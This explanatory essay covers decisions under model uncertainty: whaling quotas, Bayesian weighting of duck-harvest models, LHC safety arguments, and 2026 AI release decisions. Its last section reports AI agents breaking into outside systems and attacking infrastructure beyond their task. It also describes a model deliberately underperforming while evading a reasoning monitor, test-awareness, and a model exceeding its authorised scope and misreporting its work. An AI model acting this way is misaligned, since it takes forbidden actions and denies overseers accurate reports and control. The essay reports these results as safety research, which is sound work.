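The procedure cannot settle whether people should hunt whales at all. Morishita and Goodman (2005), of Japan's Fisheries Agency and the Institute of Cetacean Research, say in *Role and Problems of the Scientific Committee of the International Whaling Commission* that this disagreement has made the IWC seriously dysfunctional. The IWC reports that the process has not been used for commercial whaling, although it uses similar reviews to set quotas for aboriginal hunters. Norway applies the procedure to its own minke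 whaling. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and now calculates its own limits, partly with trial specifications that the IWC's Scientific Committee agreed on in 2021. The Fisheries Agency of Japan treats the waters on its Pacific side and the Okhotsk Sea as a single management area for minke whales, and calculated a limit there of 167 a year, or about 0.8 percent of an estimated 20,961 animals.

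## Duck hunting seasons: weights revised every year

Every year the US Fish and Wildlife Service decides how long Americans may hunt ducks and how many each hunter may shoot in a day. Since 1995 it has used adaptive harvest management. Like the whaling committee, the Service started with rival hypotheses about the animals, but it gave its models numerical weights instead of ranks. It revised the weights by comparing each model's forecast with the next count.

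The method began with the mallards that breed in the middle of North America. Their number has varied between about 6.2 and 11.9 million since 1992. Managers use that number to set the season in the Mississippi and Central Flyways, two of the four migration corridors into which they divide the country.

### Four models

Biologists disagreed about how hunting affects the number of ducks. If hunting deaths are *additive*, they add to natural deaths. If they are *compensatory*, hunters mostly shoot birds that would have died anyway, at least up to a point. *Adaptive Harvest Management* (Johnson, 2001), the Service's report for that year's season, gives the equations. In the compensatory models, hunting doesn't affect the survival of males until hunters kill more than 19 percent of them, the share that would die in a year without hunting. For females the figure is 36 percent.

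Biologists also disagreed about how much crowding reduces reproduction. Let $N$ be the number of mallards in millions, leaving out those in three Great Lakes states, and $P$ the number of ponds on the Canadian prairies, also in millions. The number of young females per adult female in autumn is then

$$1.108-0.113N+0.146P \quad\text{or}\quad 0.825-0.055N+0.113P,$$

depending on whether the effect of crowding is strong or weak. With the ducks and ponds of 2000, the strong version gives 0.39 and the weak version 0.58.

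Two hypotheses about deaths and two about reproduction make four models. In 1995 the Service gave each a weight of 0.25.

### One update

Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by its *likelihood*, the probability of the actual count if that model is right, and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$w_i'=\frac{w_iL_i}{\sum_j w_jL_j}.$$

In spring 2000 there were 10.5 million mallards, and hunters then took about 12.7 percent of the adult males. With these figures and the pond count, the equations give the forecasts in the table. The spring 2001 survey found 8.68 million mallards.

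The Service calculated the likelihoods by simulating the year 10,000 times under each model, with random errors in the counts and the harvest. A bell curve around each forecast, with a standard deviation of 0.42 million, is simpler and reproduces the weights the Service published.

| Model | Weight in 2000 | Forecast for 2001 (millions) | Likelihood (perfect forecast = 1) | Weight × likelihood | Weight in 2001 |
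|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, strong crowding | 0.912 | 8.5 | 0.90 | 0.823 | 0.975 |
| Additive, weak crowding | 0.088 | 9.4 | 0.24 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| Compensatory, strong crowding | 0.00001 | 10.0 | 0.006 | below 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Compensatory, weak crowding | 0.00001 | 11.1 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | 0.00001 |

The products add up to 0.844, and 0.823 divided by 0.844 is 0.975. The leading model's likelihood was about 3.7 times that of the second-ranked model, so the odds between them rose from about 10:1 to 38:1.

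Bayes' rule alone would have given the compensatory models even lower weights. The Service set a minimum weight of 0.00001 because a model whose weight reaches zero stays at zero, whatever the later evidence.

### From weights to a season

The Service chooses among a few packages of rules that it fixes in advance. The table shows the current packages for the Mississippi Flyway, with the share of adult male mallards that the Service expects hunters to take under each.

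| Season | Days | Ducks per day | Expected harvest of adult males |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0 | 0 | 0.9% (in Canada) |
| Restrictive | 30 | 3 | 5.5% |
| Moderate | 45 | 6 | 9.4% |
| Liberal | 60 | 6 | 11.1% |

A computer program finds the best package for every combination of ducks and ponds. In the 2001 version, it first averages the four forecasts, using the weights. If $f_i$ is model $i$'s forecast under season $a$, the number of ducks next spring is

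$$N'=\sum_i w_i\,f_i(N,P,a).$$

The program then solves

$$V(N,P)=\max_a\,E\big[H(a)+V(N',P')\big],$$

where $H(a)$ is the value of this year's harvest and $V(N',P')$ the value of all later harvests, given next spring's ducks and ponds. The expectation $E$ covers the weather and the imperfect link between the rules and the number of ducks that hunters shoot. Because future harvests count, the program will close a season now if that allows enough extra hunting later. In 2002 the objective also reduced the value of a harvest if it was likely to leave fewer than 8.8 million mallards.

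The weights matter because the models lead to different choices of season. The following year's report, Johnson's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2002), shows that a manager who believed either compensatory model would choose a liberal season no matter how few ducks there were. The additive model with weak crowding leads to the most cautious choices. The program averages the forecasts, so it adds no extra caution when they differ widely. This is close to the expected value rule in the power plant example.

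### The 2002 revision

In 2002 the Service corrected two faults in its method and recalculated the weights from 1995, with very different results. Under the old method, the additive model with strong crowding had 97.5 percent of the weight by 2001, and the compensatory models had been almost at zero since the first update, so the evidence seemed to have settled both arguments.

| Year | Old: additive, strong | Old: additive, weak | Old: both compensatory | New: additive, strong | New: additive, weak | New: compensatory, strong | New: compensatory, weak |
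|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1996 | 65.5% | 34.5% | 0.0% | 24.8% | 25.2% | 24.7% | 25.3% |
| 1997 | 53.0% | 46.9% | 0.1% | 23.5% | 26.9% | 23.0% | 26.6% |
| 1998 | 61.3% | 38.7% | 0.0% | 22.2% | 28.0% | 22.4% | 27.3% |
| 1999 | 60.9% | 38.4% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 47.0% | 6.0% | 38.3% |
| 2000 | 91.2% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 9.1% | 45.1% | 5.5% | 40.3% |
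| 2001 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.6% | 45.7% | 5.2% | 40.5% |
| 2002 | | | | 8.2% | 46.6% | 4.6% | 40.6% |

One fault of the old procedure was that it left out some random errors that affect every model's forecast, so it treated small differences between forecast and count as strong evidence. The revised forecast for 2001 had a standard error of about 1.4 million. If we use that in the worked update instead of 0.42 million, the leading model's weight rises from 0.912 to only 0.92.

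The other fault was a bias shared by all four models. Their forecasts were 11 percent too high on average, because of errors in the estimates of survival and reproduction that went into them. The additive model with strong crowding usually gave the lowest forecast, so it was the closest to the counts and collected the weight. If we divide the four forecasts for 2001 by 1.11, they become 7.7, 8.5, 9.0 and 10.0 million. The additive model with *weak* crowding is now closest to the count of 8.68 million, and with the old standard deviation the count favours it over the former leader by about 17 to 1. (The Service also changed the models themselves, so this is only a rough reconstruction.)

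Bayes' rule compares the models only with each other, so even when none of them is right, the weights still sum to one and one model's weight can still approach one. With enough data, nearly all the weight usually goes to the single model with the best forecasts, even if its biology is wrong or a mixture of models would forecast better. The Service's 2001 procedure assumed that one of the four models was correct. The 2002 report makes the more modest claim that updating should eventually find the best overall predictor.

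The error probably did little harm to the ducks. Johnson points out that the favoured model offset the bias, which kept the seasons in line with the number of birds. But a model that forecasts well for the wrong reason is reliable only while conditions stay similar, so managers who trusted the 97.5 percent might have been badly wrong about an unfamiliar season.

The new weights also warrant some caution, because most of the change in them came from one count in 1999, when the survey found a third more mallards than the averaged forecast. Johnson suspects that the models lack some important environmental factor. He reports that the revised forecasts differ from the counts by only 6 percent on average, but errors in opposite directions cancel in that average. Ignoring direction, the average error is about 8 percent.

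The season did not change. The Service recommended a liberal season for 2002, as it had for 2001.

### Learning as a by-product

The Service learned very little about hunting deaths from seven years of updating. Under the revised procedure, the combined weight of the two additive models rose only from 50 percent in 1995 to 55 percent in 2002. Hunters had taken between 10 and 13 percent of adult males every year, and so little variation made the effect of hunting hard to measure. If the additive model assumes that more ducks survive without hunting, it can give the same forecast as the compensatory model at the usual harvest, so their forecasts would differ only at an unusual harvest.

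The Service's approach is *passive*. It chooses the best season under the current weights and learns what it can from the next count. The program holds the weights fixed when it calculates future value. An *active* approach would include the future weights in the calculation, replacing $V(N',P')$ with $V(N',P',w')$. The program might then recommend a restrictive season in a year when a liberal one looked best, because what the Service learned from it would improve later decisions.

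Fred Johnson, William Kendall and James Dubovsky compared the passive and active approaches for mallards in 2002. They concluded that the passive approach should perform nearly as well as the best active one, given the models, objectives and packages that the Service was using. This makes sense if knowing the right model would seldom change the season. A liberal season is always best under the compensatory models, and it is also acceptable under the additive models when ducks are plentiful. An experiment would therefore deprive hunters of a good season, and often later seasons would be set no differently. The result may not apply to problems where the best action differs greatly from one model to another.

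Even slow learning depends on unusual advantages. The Service gets a new count nearly every spring, and the standard error in 2001 was less than 3 percent of the total. Mistakes are also usually small and reversible. If managers choose a liberal season when a moderate one would have been better, hunters take about 2 percent more of the adult males, and managers can correct this after a later count. A model of a rare catastrophe may go a century without a comparable test.

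Johnson notes that updating the weights also assumes a stable system, in which the same model stays the best or the best model changes slowly enough for the weights to keep up. If farmers drain many of the ponds, a model that predicted well in the 1990s may be wrong about the 2020s, and the high weight it gained from those earlier predictions will slow the shift to a better model.

### One model in place of four

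The limits on how far managers would follow the models changed soon after the revision. These limits are policy choices, so bird counts cannot revise them. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), the Flyway Councils, which represent the states, asked in 2003 for a rule against closing the season when there were at least 5.5 million mallards. The Service agreed because its analysis suggested that such closures were unnecessary for sustainable hunting. In 2008 it removed Alaskan birds from the population. Subtracting them from the limit would have lowered it to 5.25 million but made closed seasons 70 percent more frequent, so the Service chose 4.75 million, which kept the expected performance about the same.

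The Service still used weighted models for the 2007 season, but in 2022 it replaced the four mallard models with a single one. The new model has a parameter for how far hunting deaths are additive, which the Service re-estimates every year from counts, leg bands that hunters return, and the ages of the ducks they shoot. Bands are especially useful because they give direct evidence about survival, whereas counts reflect both survival and reproduction. The data go back to 1974, so they include years with stricter seasons.

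The 2024 estimates suggest that both original hypotheses about hunting deaths were too simple. Under these estimates, a typical liberal season lowers an adult male's chance of surviving the year from about 76 to 69 percent. That chance would fall to 66 percent if hunting deaths were fully additive and stay at 76 if they were fully compensatory. If these estimates are right, the divided weights of 2002 were closer to the truth than the near certainty of 2001. Allowing a continuous range of possibilities also avoids a forced choice between two extremes, although the model can still be wrong in ways that its parameters do not cover.

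The newer system reacts more slowly because, under a 2013 policy change, officials choose each season in the previous autumn, before they have that year's spring count. For example, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Waterfowl Population Status Report 2026* (2026) is meant to help set the 2027–28 season. Simulations suggested that the delay would do little harm. The pandemic also prevented the survey in 2020 and disrupted it in 2021, so the Service filled the gap with the model's predictions, which cannot be used to test the model.

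The recommendation has hardly changed as the weights have been revised. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2023) reports 6.22 million mallards, the lowest total since at least 1992, and still recommends a liberal season for 2024. The Arkansas Game and Fish Commission reported that federal rules also allowed a liberal season for 2026–27, and its waterfowl coordinator, Brett Leach, said liberal seasons had been in place since 1995. Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* expects another liberal season for 2027–28.

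As of 2024, the Service had no experience with the moderate or restrictive packages in their current form, so it estimated their effects by scaling down from liberal seasons. Under its 2025 rules, with 5 million ponds and a liberal season the year before, the recommendation would become moderate if mallards fell to about 5 million, and the season would close if they fell to about 4 million.

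## The Large Hadron Collider: the chance that the safety argument is wrong

In 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was preparing to switch on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which would collide protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. Some people had asked whether the collisions could create something that would destroy the Earth. Unlike duck managers, who can correct a bad season after the next count, CERN could not have corrected such a mistake. It had to rely on arguments that the machine was safe, so the decision depended partly on how much to trust them.

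Physicists had faced similar questions before. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, describes a committee that met in Berkeley in 1978 to discuss whether an accelerator there might create ultra-dense matter that would swallow the planet. After a day and a half, the committee agreed that it would not. In 1999, letters in *Scientific American* and an article in *The Sunday Times* raised the same fear about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, and the laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the risk.

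### Cosmic rays and dense stars

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by the physicists Jaffe, Busza and two colleagues, considers three disasters. A microscopic black hole might grow by absorbing the matter around it. Empty space might drop into a lower-energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light. Or the collisions might produce a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains many strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei and convert them, and might eventually convert the whole Earth. This would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough, those lumps to be negatively charged, and the collider to produce one. The reviewers thought each condition unlikely.

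The reviewers also had evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have caused high-energy collisions for billions of years. About $10^{47}$ collisions comparable to RHIC's have taken place in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and none has changed the state of empty space. RHIC would add about $2\times10^{11}$, so the reviewers put the chance that it would trigger such a change below $2\times10^{-36}$.

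The argument is weaker for strangelets and black holes because a cosmic ray usually hits something at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and may break up or fly through the Moon or the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head on, and the products can be slow enough to stay. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore looked at collisions between cosmic rays in space. Some strangelets from these collisions would be slow enough to be swept up by new stars, which would later explode. From the observed rate of stellar explosions, they calculated that the chance of disaster was below $2\times10^{-9}$ per year of running RHIC. But as Jaffe and colleagues point out, this limit fails if strangelets last long enough to do harm on Earth but decay before they reach a star.

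For the LHC, CERN commissioned Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. They estimate that over $3\times10^{22}$ cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have hit the Earth, equivalent to about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes. To deal with slow black holes, they use three further arguments:

1. Any microscopic black hole should decay almost immediately, partly through Hawking radiation. Physicists broadly agree that this radiation exists, although no experiment has detected it directly.
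2. If black holes did not decay, most would be electrically charged. Charged black holes from cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which are still here.
3. If black holes were both stable and neutral, cosmic rays would also have created them in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed these stars long before their observed ages.

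Ellis and colleagues conclude that there is "no basis for any conceivable threat". Their review gives no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five reviewers, spoke at a conference of figures below $10^{-40}$.

### The residual term

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a figure like this is not the probability of disaster. It is the probability of disaster *if the argument behind it is sound*. Write $X$ for the disaster, $A$ for a sound argument and $\neg A$ for a flawed one. Then

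$$P(X)=P(A)\,P(X\mid A)+P(\neg A)\,P(X\mid\neg A).$$

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, or $10^{-9}$. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. Even with a flaw, we think disaster very unlikely, and call that one in a thousand too. The total is

$$0.999\times10^{-9}+10^{-3}\times10^{-3}\approx1.001\times10^{-6},$$

which is about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the report had claimed $10^{-40}$ instead of $10^{-9}$, the total would fall by only a tenth of a percent.

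The same correction applies to a set of weighted models. Let $r$ be the *residual weight*, the weight kept for the possibility that every listed model is wrong, and $h_0$ the hazard in that case. The weighted mean hazard becomes

$$(1-r)\sum_i w_i h_i+r\,h_0.$$

A logic tree whose branch weights sum to one sets the residual weight $r$ to zero. In the example of the plant with three models, this would matter little for limited operation, because with a residual weight of 1 percent the mean stays below the limit of $10^{-4}$ unless $h_0$ is above about 0.9 percent a year. The residual term matters most when the stated risk is very small and the harm is very large.

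Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty is likely to raise a risk estimate as low as one in a billion, because almost any other figure is higher. They accept that, in general, uncertainty could just as well lower an estimate.

### How often arguments fail

To estimate $P(\neg A)$, Ord and colleagues start with retractions. In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. Researchers using a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, but many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat the rate as a lower bound on the share of papers with serious flaws. They accept that physics may have a lower rate than medicine.

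They also divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The *theory* may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing about heat from radioactivity. The *model* may leave something out. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. The *calculation* may contain a mistake. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, so the authors consider one error per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess for risk analysts. The argument of Dar and colleagues has around 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing one.

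The safety case for RHIC did have a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. They corrected for this effect and still found a risk below $10^{-12}$ a year. The episode supports the claim that experts miss serious flaws, but it is also an example of a flawed argument with a correct conclusion. Retraction rates may help us estimate $P(\neg A)$ but are almost useless for estimating $P(X\mid\neg A)$.

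### Independent arguments

A second argument can greatly reduce the residual term. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing because of a flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But if there is also a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake that would ruin both, the chance that both fail is at least one in 10,000, and adding more arguments vulnerable to the same mistake would not bring it below that.

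Kent (2003) warns in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the safety arguments for RHIC are less independent than they look. The limits from the Moon and stars rely on theory, as the theoretical case against strangelets does, because physicists need theory to work out how a strangelet from a cosmic ray would behave. If the theory is wrong, both arguments may fail.

The connection between two of the arguments probably strengthens the safety case for black holes at the LHC. A stable black hole could lose its charge only by a process that depends on much the same physics as Hawking radiation. If that physics is wrong, black holes may not decay, but they would probably also stay charged. The survival of the Earth and the Sun would then be evidence that they are harmless. The argument from dense stars covers the remaining case, in which black holes are both stable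 and neutral. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails.

Independent reviewers matter too. CERN described the panel behind its first LHC review, in 2003, as independent. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), CERN never described the 2008 group that way. The title page of that group's review, by Ellis and colleagues, lists four of the five members under CERN's theory division. The physicist Francesco Calogero had suggested in 2000 that Brookhaven use two teams, one to assess the danger objectively and one to try to prove that the experiments were dangerous. Kapusta thinks physicists already enjoy attacking each other's arguments, and Dar and colleagues found a gap in the argument from the Moon. A second team would still be a cheap precaution, because it would have a reason to keep looking for dangers after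 everyone else was satisfied.

### The risk if the argument is wrong

The weakest part of the calculation is $P(X\mid\neg A)$. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to give it. They suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and that the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would then have to be below 0.15 percent. They think it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument.

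Other people might find 0.15 percent absurdly high, and the answer depends almost entirely on whether they are right. The table keeps the chance of a flaw at one in 10,000.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Residual term | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 6,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-7}$ | 650 |
| 1 in a million | $10^{-10}$ | 0.65 |
| 1 in a billion | $10^{-13}$ | 0.00065 |

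Jaffe and colleagues object that no limit on the risk is possible "if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". Dar and colleagues similarly note that someone can always invent a hypothesis that defeats a safety argument.

The online essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* considers a person who calculates Bob's chance of winning a lottery. She may have misunderstood how the lottery works, but she has no reason to think that her mistake favours Bob, so his chance stays about the same. By the same reasoning, if a safety argument is flawed, a sensible starting point for the missing number is the probability one would have given without the argument, which need not be anywhere near even odds.

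This leaves a lot of room for disagreement. If an assessor treats the four conditions for a strangelet disaster as independent and gives each a one in ten chance, the risk is one in 10,000. If she gives each a one in a hundred chance, the risk is one in a hundred million. The objection is therefore valid against any particular value of the residual term, but it does not justify the stated figure, because someone who cannot estimate the risk given a flaw has no grounds for setting it to zero.

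### Would this forbid everything?

Ord and colleagues argue that even if a tiny chance of an enormous loss is enough to stop a collider, it does not rule out dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, but they reply that we know of no plausible way it could. *Not* dropping the pencil therefore seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel.

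This works well for pencils but less well for colliders. Physicists can describe how a strangelet would consume the Earth, though hardly any expect it to happen. But a collider might also lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and Kent accepts that the chance of this may not be small compared with the risks he is discussing. Someone has to judge whether the possible harms and benefits are close enough to cancel, because the formula does not determine this.

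Ord and colleagues also apply their method to their own paper. If there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and we should take the report's $10^{-9}$ at face value, and a 10 percent chance that the figure should be $10^{-6}$, the weighted estimate is still $0.9\times10^{-9}+0.1\times10^{-6}$, or about $10^{-7}$, a hundred times the report's figure.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the same worry, usually called Pascal's mugging, in the context of AI. It argues that the worry has little relevance there, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny.

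### How small is small enough?

Jaffe and colleagues declined to say what risk would be acceptable. The first version of their review described some limits as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", although one of those limits allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. They removed the phrase after Kent objected. Kent also corrected Dar and colleagues, who had taken their risk limit of $2\times10^{-9}$ a year to mean that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. At that rate, RHIC would have a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth in that time.

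Kent prefers to express the risk in expected deaths. Over RHIC's planned ten years, the limit from Dar and colleagues is $2\times10^{-8}$, which for six billion people gives 120 expected deaths. He stresses that this is an upper limit and that the real risk may be zero. But if the limit alone is supposed to reassure people, they should be willing to accept a risk that high, and he doubts that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

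Kent derives a stricter standard from British rules on nuclear waste, which he reads as forbidding a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. Allowing the same number of expected deaths from an event that would kill everyone gives a limit of about $10^{-15}$ a year. If future generations count equally, the loss might be $10^{17}$ lives and the limit would be about $10^{-22}$ a year. Some physicists favour a much looser "asteroid test", which accepts any new risk below the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about $10^{-9}$ a year. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse this on the grounds that far more die of natural causes.

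Kent's standard is very hard to meet once the residual term is included. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below $10^{-11}$ a year to meet even his looser limit, and it is hard to imagine evidence for that. He suggests agreeing on limits well before an experiment, doing more research, and perhaps testing the relevant physics in a cautious first stage. Ellis and colleagues describe such a test. The first thousand heavy-ion collisions at the LHC would be enough for an initial check of the model their strangelet argument relies on. That would be useful, although those collisions would carry some of the risk themselves.

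The American judge Richard Posner included the benefits in the calculation in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, whose figures Parson (2007) reviews in *The Big One*. Posner valued RHIC's research at $250 million a year, for a net benefit of about $400 million after costs. He put the loss of humanity at $600 trillion and the risk at one in ten million a year. Over ten years, with future losses discounted at 3 percent a year, the risk costs about $500 million, so the project loses $100 million overall.

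Parson shows how easily the result changes. If the risk is set at the limit from Dar and colleagues, its cost falls to about $10 million and the project is worthwhile. But Posner had valued each life at only $50,000. A more conventional value, 40 to 100 times higher, raises the cost to between $400 million and $1 billion and removes the net benefit again. Parson doubts that such numbers will settle the decision, which he expects to depend on how people weigh prudence against the pursuit of knowledge. Kapusta reports that Posner wanted a federal board with the power to forbid research that posed an "undue risk to human survival".

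CERN went ahead, and the LHC has produced high-energy collisions since 2010 without a disaster. This is very weak evidence against a risk of one in a million, since a machine with that risk would almost certainly have run safely too.

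## Release decisions at AI companies in 2026

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems release new ones every few months. Each time, they have to judge whether people could use the system to do great harm, and whether it might do harm that nobody asked for. Unlike CERN, they can test the system first and release only some of its abilities. (The industry calls these systems "models", a word best kept here for hazard models.)

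Most of these companies use *capability thresholds*. A company defines a level of dangerous ability in advance, tests each new system for it, and requires certain safeguards if the system reaches it. Someone then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough. OpenAI first published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the ability to improve AI systems, and its levels include High and Critical.

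### GPT-6 Astra: a restricted release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, a system it was still developing. A system is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. So is one that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target given only the goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. As under the worst-case rule, the more dangerous hypothesis affected the decision once OpenAI could not rule it out.

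The later evidence was mixed, and OpenAI chose the higher level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra found several unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into an attack that ran code outside the browser's protections. This took 29 hours against a version that lacked some protections, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12. But the outside security firm Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

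OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways Astra might cause severe harm. A malicious person could use it to attack protected systems, or it could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. For misuse, the system card lists three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions. These are outlines of hazard models, since they describe how a harm could occur but not how often.

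OpenAI delayed parts of the work on Astra for several weeks, then released a restricted version on 3 September rather than releasing it in full or withholding it. Astra completed 2.4 percent of test requests to write a demonstration attack under the default settings and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders.

Attackers will try to get around the restriction. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of cyber requests written to trick it, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds other layers, including classifiers that check for harmful content. If a classifier missed one in ten of the requests that Astra failed to refuse, 0.85 percent of the set would get through. If it missed the same requests as Astra, all 8.5 percent would. For biology, OpenAI trains the refusals and the classifiers separately to make their mistakes overlap less. The independence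 of CERN's safety arguments matters for the same reason.

OpenAI's criterion was that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and leadership decided. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the part of the system card on severe risks gives probabilities for any of the scenarios or weights for the two pathways. The advisory group also had a longer internal report, which OpenAI keeps private partly because attackers could use it.

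### Two tests that disagree

The evidence on unauthorised actions is mixed, which shows why weights would be useful. During an earlier security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. OpenAI then built a test that tempted a system to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack through a target's software suppliers.

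The two tests rank the systems in opposite orders. These results are compatible because the tests put the systems in different situations, and an overall judgment depends on which situation is more like real use.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges in its launch summary that Astra may also be harder to monitor. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide the attempt. A monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of its predecessor's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the system covertly tried to underperform.

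Astra was following instructions, so this does not show that it hides its abilities on its own. But the possibility that it does matters more than a weakness in a single test, because a system that recognises tests and changes its behaviour could make all the results look better. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.8 percent of tasks, up from 2.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A weighted scheme would keep some weight on this possibility, and more tests of the same kind would do little to reduce that weight.

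### Reached or not reached

OpenAI's biological assessment of Astra shows how much judgment goes into setting a threshold. OpenAI used four tests of laboratory knowledge to decide whether Astra had reached the High level, which concerns help for novices with known threats. It set the thresholds for three tests near the 80th percentile of human experts and the threshold for the tacit knowledge test at the experts' consensus score. Because Astra refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts refusals as correct.

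| Test | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra crossed two thresholds on the plain scores and three on the adjusted ones. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. This is sensible, since someone might get around the refusals, but it makes both the measurement and the classification cautious. Astra stayed below the thresholds on all four tests for the Critical level, which concerns help for experts with new threats. OpenAI says setting a threshold was difficult for three of the four, and that it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

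When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it similarly judged that the system had reached its CB-1 threshold, for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, for novel ones. The thresholds imply two hazard models, one in which an attacker with limited skills gets help with a known weapon and one in which a more capable group develops a new one. The criterion for release was that the system had not crossed CB-2, so the decision did not depend on the safeguards for that threshold.

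A yes-or-no finding of this kind gives the more dangerous hypothesis a weight of either zero or one. Suppose a company is 95 percent sure that a system is below the higher threshold. With the lower level of safeguards, the hazard of a catastrophe is $10^{-5}$ a year if the company is right and $10^{-3}$ if it is wrong. The weighted mean is

$$0.95\times10^{-5}+0.05\times10^{-3}\approx6\times10^{-5},$$

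which is six times the hazard that the finding suggests. "Not reached" may be the best description of the system and still be a poor guide to the risk.

### One version shelved, the next released

In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done. The hazard model for this decision is the second of Astra's two pathways, in which a system exceeds its instructions and gives its users a false account of its work.

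The release decision seems to have depended partly on a comparison with the previous model. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said that the new version did worse than the previous one on two safety evaluations, which the article does not identify. The press accounts give no failure rates, probabilities or weights. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that GPT-6.1 was better at persisting with difficult tasks, and that OpenAI planned to investigate the decline in safety while continuing to refine the underlying system. Persistence probably conflicts with obedience to some extent, because an agent that works around obstacles to finish a task may do the same with the limits set on it.

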